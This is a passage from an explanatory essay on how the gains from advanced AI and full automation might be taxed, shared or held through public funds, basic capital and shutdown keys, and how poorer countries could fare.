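The rate rises if people are less willing to wait for a richer future. Under one common assumption about that willingness, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% for the same growth. The first harvest would be 12.7 instead of 4.8, but later harvests would grow by only 7% a year. Both rates are based on the assumptions that the owners cannot move their machines elsewhere and that the government wants only what is best for its people.

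Company taxes already fall on legal entities rather than people, so they could be a starting point for a harvest tax. But Korinek and Lockwood note that companies can usually deduct the wear on their machines and the interest on their debts, which exempts much of the ordinary return on investment. A harvest tax would have to cover that return.

### Chips rather than tokens

A popular idea is to tax AI by the token, the small unit of text that companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect such a tax to raise a dwindling share of national income. In their model, production needs both thinking and physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking, it can be copied onto any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners'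 share of income rises towards 100%. A 50% tax on AI software would raise 10% of national income while software earned 20% of that income, but only 0.5% once software's share had fallen to 1%.

They conclude that under full automation, only policies that target capital ownership or capital income will reduce inequality. One is universal basic capital. Another is a basic income that the state funds from a tax on capital and raises as capital income grows. If the payment only kept up with prices, it would soon matter little. At 18% growth, it would fall from a tenth of mean income to a hundredth in 14 years.

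The word "only" overstates their results, which show that taxes on consumption, land and energy also reduce inequality, though less strongly or reliably. Their model also leaves out land. If land became the scarcest input, as Barnett expects, its owners would receive much of the income, and a land tax would be one of the best ways to collect part of it. Owners also cannot move land to a tax haven. But Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's estimate that natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so such a tax could not yet replace many wages.

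Governments could also collect the money before anyone builds the machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits if inspectors could count the machines.

A 50% tax on capital income, shared equally, would give people the same incomes as an equal share in half the capital. But the taxed owners would still hold all the capital, and would have reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly.

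### Who would control the assets?

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) therefore compare the schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital as well as its income.

| Scheme | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Private owners | The state may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state | The state still gets dividends |
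| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Citizens still get dividends |

Trammell and Ho don't think the greater control is necessarily worth having. They point to the pensions and disability benefits that rich countries already pay. Rich taxpayers also help enforce taxes on one another, since each one's taxes pay for courts that punish the others for cheating. Trammell and Ho think this could continue indefinitely, but a shock might break it.

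Even people who want control could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead. People may save too little. Wide ownership may protect everyone from a few over-powerful owners, a benefit that individual buyers don't consider. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, or invest in private companies that are closed to them.

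If people are free to sell their stakes, ownership can end up in a few hands, as it did in Russia. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and speculators ended up with much of the industry. Growiec and colleagues would prevent this by forbidding people to sell or accumulate stakes, but then a family with a sudden medical bill could not use its stake to pay it.

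A state fund avoids this problem but concentrates a great deal of power. A president who controlled the fund would have votes in every large AI company as well as command of the army. Stakes owned by individuals would be harder to take over, but they might not give people much say, because small American investors usually vote only about 30% of their shares.

Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of land, paid in cash. Every adult American would receive an equal part of the proceeds, which Altman thought could be worth $13,500 a year within a decade. If citizens kept all their shares, they would own about 40% of these companies after 20 years, and so would receive part of the income that goes to capital.

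dr_s doubted that it would last. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes shares as just "pieces of paper" if a handful of people control access to the AI, because those people could stop paying whenever they liked. The objection is sound, but it applies to rich shareholders too, who depend, as Christiano noted, on courts and police to back their claims. So the plan's safety depends less on who owns the shares than on who can give the machines orders.

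### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious of the current American proposals on 18 June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI would hand over half their shares to a public fund. Companies that also had other businesses would have to split them off. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. The president would choose seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought would harm the public.

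*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That would leave almost nothing from the initial $350 billion for the health care, education and housing that the fund is eventually meant to support. But the stake would grow with the companies. If they earned half of all income in an economy ten times as large, a half stake in them would earn a quarter of that economy's income, or two and a half times today's mean income for every person.

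The fund might have to sell shares to pay its 5%, because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Selling 5% of its holdings each year would halve the public's stake in about 14 years, perhaps just before it became valuable.

Each American's part of the fund would be worth about $20,000 at first. Anyone with less than about $40,000 in AI shares would therefore gain more than they lost, if the shares kept their value. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the fund lost value. That is only partly right. The government would owe nobody anything, but its shares would also lose value and the public's payments would shrink.

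Policy analysts interviewed by The Center Square, a news service, said the bill would drive AI companies offshore and put American ones at a disadvantage. The bill tries to prevent such moves by taxing companies that move abroad but keep mostly the same shareholders or are still managed from the United States. That would stop a company from escaping the tax just by re-registering abroad, but founders could still start new companies in places like London or Abu Dhabi.

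Korinek and Lockwood explain that a one-off levy is attractive in theory because, if nobody expects it, nobody can avoid it and it does not reduce the return on new investment. In practice, owners would fear another levy and invest less. Sanders's tax would recur across the industry, since every new company would owe half its shares on reaching $200 million in revenue. An investor who expected a start-up to reach that threshold would pay only about half as much for a stake in it.

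The fund would also give the government a conflict of interest. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion. Any government that taxes profits has this conflict to some extent, but the American tax on company profits is only 21%. The commissioners would have to protect workers and public safety while keeping the fund solvent, and those aims could easily clash.

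### The White House and the companies

President Trump also wants a public stake. In June he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", Zuckerman reports. Vice President JD Vance said Trump would rather give people a stake than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake.

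Trump's government has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining companies, but citizens receive no dividends from them. Zuckerman adds that economists on both left and right object to a fund because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money. If the government borrowed at 4% and the fund's shares returned 7%, taxpayers would gain, but they would be left with the debt if the AI boom collapsed. Taxpayers would avoid that risk if companies gave the shares away or handed them over as a tax.

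In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described such a gift. At OpenAI's June value of about $850 billion, 5% would be worth roughly $125 per American and, at a 4% return, would earn each of them $5 a year. The government would also own part of a company it is supposed to regulate, and even a small stake might win the company considerable goodwill.

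OpenAI had already suggested a fund for every citizen in its April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company's web page for the paper calls the ideas "early and exploratory". Anthropic put forward its own plans in June. The reporter Hwang noted that neither company had said how much money or equity AI companies should contribute, which is the most important number.

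In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for work, the state could fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. But Americans owe capital gains tax only when they sell an asset, and their heirs owe nothing on gains made before the owner's death, so a founder can live on loans against shares and never pay the tax. A higher rate would not fix this. Congress would have to tax the gains while people still held the shares, or at death.

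Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page published with the essay, matches policies to levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the company proposes expanding capital accounts and training. At 10%, it proposes mainly expanding unemployment insurance, and it would consider basic income, public funds and equity sharing only if unemployment became unprecedented. This avoids taxing people to prepare for mass unemployment that may never happen. But workers would have to press for the largest transfers just when employers least needed their labour, unless Congress had already passed a law triggering those transfers at a set level of unemployment.

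Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) says that governments may need to consider the pace of AI's rollout if they cannot share its gains well enough. Slower automation would give people more time to win a lasting claim to those gains while they still had bargaining power.

### Children's accounts and grid connections

American law already provides a small form of universal basic capital. The government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. If it grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 by then and could provide about $135 a year at a 4% return.

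Accounts like these can now hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to let them hold shares in AI companies and to open them to more people. Hwang reports that the plan would include adults entering the labour market and workers whose jobs are at risk. Index funds already own Nvidia, Microsoft and other listed companies that profit from AI, so allowing AI shares would matter most for companies that stay private. The amount of money needed is a bigger problem, since a person would need $500,000 to earn $20,000 a year at 4%.

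In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private wealth. He wants the public to get a stake in return for things AI companies need, and electricity is an obvious example. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the British grid, and Byrne says companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

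This approach has an advantage over schemes that rely on workers' bargaining power, because machines would still need land and electricity under full automation. But the state has the most leverage before it grants the connection. Like the American towns that can refuse a data centre, it would also struggle to get a portion of profits made elsewhere. To do so, Britain would have to ask for shares in the parent company, and only a country with unusually good sites or plentiful power could expect to get them.

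### What could hold a promise in place?

Britain has tried giving children capital. From 2005 the government put at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for every child born since September 2002. A new government, short of money, stopped the payments, and children born after 2 January 2011 got nothing, but those who already had accounts kept them. Politicians found it easy to cancel future deposits, which is a reason to hand over capital early rather than promise it in instalments.

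Elsewhere, governments have taken individual accounts too. Argentina's Congress nationalised the country's private pension funds in 2008, when they held nearly $30 billion of workers' savings. Two years later, Hungary's government told workers that they would lose their future state pensions unless they moved their private pension savings to the state, and nearly all of them did. Both countries were democracies with millions of account holders who could vote, so although wide ownership makes it politically harder to take people's assets, it does not guarantee their safety.

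A constitution can make the share even harder to take away. Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the range of his tax, mainly so that voters could not keep raising it. An amendment could also set a minimum, and Alaska's oil fund suggests that politicians respect a constitutional limit more than an ordinary law. An American amendment needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so it would be very hard to pass or repeal.

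The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in 2009 that a typical national constitution survives for less than 20 years. Even one that lasts works only if officials and soldiers obey the courts. If machines replace those officials and soldiers, somebody has to make the machines obey the courts. Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and banning their use within the country.

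Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen ownership of particular machines and a switch to shut them down, much as workers can strike. They offer this as an extreme case and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly, for instance if the switches could destroy essential infrastructure. dr_s had a similar idea, dividing a cryptographic key among all citizens, but left open how to stop one person from freezing the country.

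Cryptographers have had a solution to that part since 1979, when Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it but a smaller group learns nothing about it. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each person receives one point on the line. One point gives no information about the height, but any two determine the line and therefore the secret. Using a curve that takes more points to determine raises the number of people required, in principle to millions.

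Citizens might be given the power to shut robots down if, say, a third of the population acted together, since they could hardly approve every order a robot received. A ruler could defeat this by keeping people from organising. Alternatively, the robots could stop each year unless enough people renewed their permission. This would give ordinary people more power because the ruler would need their active consent, but a failed vote or a cyberattack could shut down hospitals and farms.

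Neither arrangement would help if police robots could force people to use their keys, or if a government could build new machines without the lock. The lock would have to be in place before machines took over policing, and outsiders would have to inspect the factories that make the chips. Inspection is conceivable because very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. Most of them are in Taiwan, so American or British voters could not arrange inspections by themselves.

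## What about people in countries that own little of the AI?

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI companies. A garment worker in Bangladesh can't vote on American taxes, and the fund that Bernie Sanders proposes would pay her nothing. Until now, people in poor countries have become better off mainly when their countries caught up with richer ones by putting people to work.

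### Rice or factories

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, recall that advisers once told South Korea to specialise in rice. The country judged that nobody got rich by growing rice, so it exported cheap manufactured goods instead. The exports created jobs and earned foreign currency to buy better equipment. As firms and workers learned, they moved on to more complicated products.

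A poor country can grow by importing machines and methods that already exist, while a rich one has to invent something new. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, a country with a tenth of a rich country's capital per worker and the same technology produces 40% as much per worker, and each unit of its capital earns four times as much. Investors therefore have a reason to build there, though bad roads, schools and courts deter many of them. Even so, Trammell and Patel note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest over about the past 75 years.

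Many poorer countries have recently stopped catching up with rich ones, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Newswav's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a ’lost decade’* reports a projection that, in developing economies other than China and India, income per person relative to rich countries will not return to its pre-pandemic level until after 2028.

### When spare workers stop attracting machines

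Under full automation, a machine's owner would earn no more by placing it in a country with many underemployed people than anywhere else, because it would run without workers.

| A country with a tenth of the capital per person | While machines need workers | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Its income per person, compared with the rich country's | 40% | 10% |
| What a unit of its capital earns, by comparison | Four times as much | The same |
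| If both countries save the same share of income | It catches up | The gap stays |

Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz, conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A poor country could catch up by saving a larger share of its income. If capital earned 10% a year everywhere, and the poor country reinvested 90% of its income while the rich one reinvested half, a tenfold income gap would close in about 60 years. But people who had lost their wages could hardly save that much.

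Korinek and Stiglitz also show how a country could become poorer outright. In their model, a poor country has only labour and exports what its workers make to rich countries, which combine those goods with capital. A new technology then shifts some tasks from labour to capital. Suppose this cuts labour's share of world income from 60% to 50%, and the world has three units of capital per worker (at one unit per worker, the old and new technologies would produce the same output). World output rises by 12%, but wages fall by 7%, and so does the poor country's total income. With ten units of capital per worker, output would rise by 26% and wages by 5%.

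A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers if both lived in its country, but here the winners live abroad. The loss might be temporary, because more productive machines encourage owners to build more of them, which can raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers recover this way in the simplest version of the model, but may not if land or minerals are scarce. If machines replace workers completely, the long-run gains go to whoever owns the natural resources.

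Some countries could not easily live off their own production, even if the people abandoned by dr_s's 10,000 owners might be able to. Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothes, and it needs that income to buy fuel, wheat and fertiliser. Working abroad would not help if employers there no longer wanted workers. Migrants sent roughly $685 billion home to poorer countries in 2024, mostly from their wages.

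Limits on migration may speed up automation. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that rich countries keep wages for unskilled work high by keeping foreign workers out, which makes it profitable to invent machines to do that work. Once those machines exist, companies can install them cheaply in countries with plenty of workers.

### When foreigners own the machines

Automation could greatly increase a poor country's output and still leave its residents poor. Suppose the country produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers, 20 to local owners and 20 to foreign owners, so residents receive 80. Machines then take over all the work and triple output to 300, but foreigners own four-fifths of the machines. Residents now receive 60, a quarter less than before.

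In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, it makes no difference to residents whether foreigners receive the income from AI or autonomous machines keep it, because residents lose it either way. Inequality among residents may even fall, but only because the largest fortunes belong to people elsewhere, which leaves the country as a whole with less income.

The comparison is too pessimistic if the country can tax the foreign owners, as Ireland does well. Foreign companies own so much of Ireland's output that its adjusted national income is less than 60% of its GDP, yet company taxes bring in more than a quarter of its tax revenue. But Ireland attracted those companies partly by taxing them lightly, and this could not work for a hundred countries all undercutting one another.

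Poorer countries find foreign digital companies harder to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that when these companies take business from local firms, they also shrink the local tax base. A multinational can charge its local branch almost everything the branch earns for software, so that the profit appears in a country with low taxes. Meanwhile, taxes on wages bring in less just as more people need help.

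The Philippines' tax base is particularly exposed, because about 1.8 million people there work in call centres and other outsourced services, mostly for foreign clients. If a bank in Manila replaces its call centre with American software, the government loses tax on the wages but can tax the bank's higher profit and perhaps the imported service. If a bank in New York does the same, the Philippines loses the wages and can tax neither the profit nor the software. The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would not replace the lost revenue, since they raise money only from what residents can still afford to buy.

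### Free models and scarce chips

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is far more hopeful. It suggests AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying these countries "do not need large models or big data centers".

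Several companies already publish capable models that anyone can download and adapt to a local language. A model that can diagnose an illness or advise a farmer about soil is most useful where doctors and agronomists are scarce. Poor countries also stand to lose a smaller share of their jobs at first. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk, less than a third of the rate in rich ones.

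This is a good argument about the next decade, though many people still lack access. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, but only about 5% do in many low-income ones. The argument is weaker under full automation. If hardware then earned nearly all the income, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a country could get the model for free but would still have to buy the hardware, which is the expensive part.

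Cheaper goods would help any country that still had something to sell. If robots became ten times cheaper and the price of copper stayed the same, a tonne of copper would buy ten times as many robots. Trammell and Patel think natural resources would do little to close the gap between countries, because they account for only about 5% of world income. But 5% of an economy ten times as large would be half of today's world income. Countries rich in minerals could therefore become much better off even as they fell further behind the countries that own the AI.

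Countries rich in natural resources would not keep all the income from them, because foreigners own some of the resources. In South Africa, they own about half. AI may also find ways to use less of a mineral, which would hurt the countries that export it, just as labour-saving machines hurt countries that export labour-intensive goods. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later imposed quotas. The price more than doubled, but many makers of electric cars had already switched to batteries without cobalt, and a high price encourages others to follow.

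### What the Gulf had to offer

Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirates needed American permission to import the best chips, and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.

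Those shares could give Abu Dhabi a claim on profits made anywhere, but it bought them with money it already had. Its state funds manage well over a trillion dollars, and it has few citizens. A poor country with strong sunshine and empty land could offer a site but not the capital. It would also compete with every other sunny place, because robot factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere. As long as sites are plentiful, the country could charge little more for its land than its competitors would.

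### Small gaps in the forecasts

International bodies have estimated how AI might affect the gap between countries, but for much milder changes than full automation. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), scaled the gains by how much of each country's work AI can affect and how prepared the country is to use it. These are the estimated increases in output after ten years:

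| | If AI raises productivity slowly | If it raises productivity faster |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

If export controls or other barriers halved the productivity gains in poorer countries, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it.

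The World Trade Organization forecasts larger gains with a similar pattern. Its director-general said incomes could rise by about 14% in richer countries by 2040 but only 8% in poorer ones if the digital divide persists, Nova News reports. If low-income countries halved the gap in digital infrastructure, their incomes would rise by 15%, according to the South Asian Herald.

These gaps are small. In the IMF paper's faster case, AI raises American output relative to that of low-income countries by 2.6% over the decade. A poor country that grew one percentage point a year faster than the United States for other reasons would close that gap in less than three years. Everyone also gains in these forecasts, partly because they leave out most of what could go wrong. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include unemployment, so it cannot show what happens to a country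 whose exports depend on cheap labour.

Estimates for the same region also differ widely. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could undo half a century of catching up by poorer countries, but also says it could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. That would raise output by more than 20% in a decade, compared with 3% for emerging Asian economies in the IMF paper's faster case. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect a temporary but possibly long-lasting gap between richer and poorer economies. In their model, poorer economies adopt AI later than richer ones and initially grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive.

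So far, the clearest winners have been countries that make the hardware. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts for early 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short. Malaysia and Thailand are not rich, so a country can profit from the boom without owning AI companies. But these countries earn the money from factories that still employ people, and few of the poorest countries have such factories.

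### Who would have to agree?

Korinek and Stiglitz would like any universal basic income to cover everyone in the world, not just people lucky enough to be born in the right place. But no institution has the power to tax the winners in one country and pay the losers in another. Governments could start with company taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz favour using a formula to divide each multinational's worldwide profit between countries, so that companies could no longer choose where to report it. The amount poor countries could tax would depend on the formula. If they had 20% of an AI company's users but only 3% of its sales, they could tax 20% of its profit under a formula based on users, but only 3% under one based on sales.

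Governments have tried something similar. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in outline to let the countries where customers live tax part of the largest companies' profits. The treaty could take effect only if at least 30 countries ratified it, including the home countries of at least 60% of the companies affected. That gave the United States an effective veto. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States.

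A global tax on capital would need even broader agreement, because one country that stayed out could attract the machines. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital move there faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will take most of a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but if capital earns 100%, it will take less than a year. Today other countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its small population keeps its economy small, but a haven full of robots might outgrow them all.

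Korinek and Stiglitz hope rich countries will share the gains from AI with poor countries to prevent a backlash against globalisation. That reason would weaken once rich countries no longer needed poor countries' goods, minerals or customers.

Poor countries could take some steps without rich countries' permission. Korinek and Stiglitz propose that they form a joint competition authority, which could set terms for AI companies as the European Union does for American technology firms. Its power would depend on companies wanting to sell to its members' citizens, so it would have the most influence while those citizens still earned wages.

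A government could also buy shares in foreign AI and chip companies for its people, as Norway's fund does. This would take money but no treaty. India holds roughly $700 billion in foreign reserves, and putting a tenth of that into shares would buy each Indian a stake of about $50. The shares' value would also depend on foreign governments, which could freeze them, as Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Spreading the money across several countries would reduce this risk, though not by much if most of the valuable companies were in two of them.
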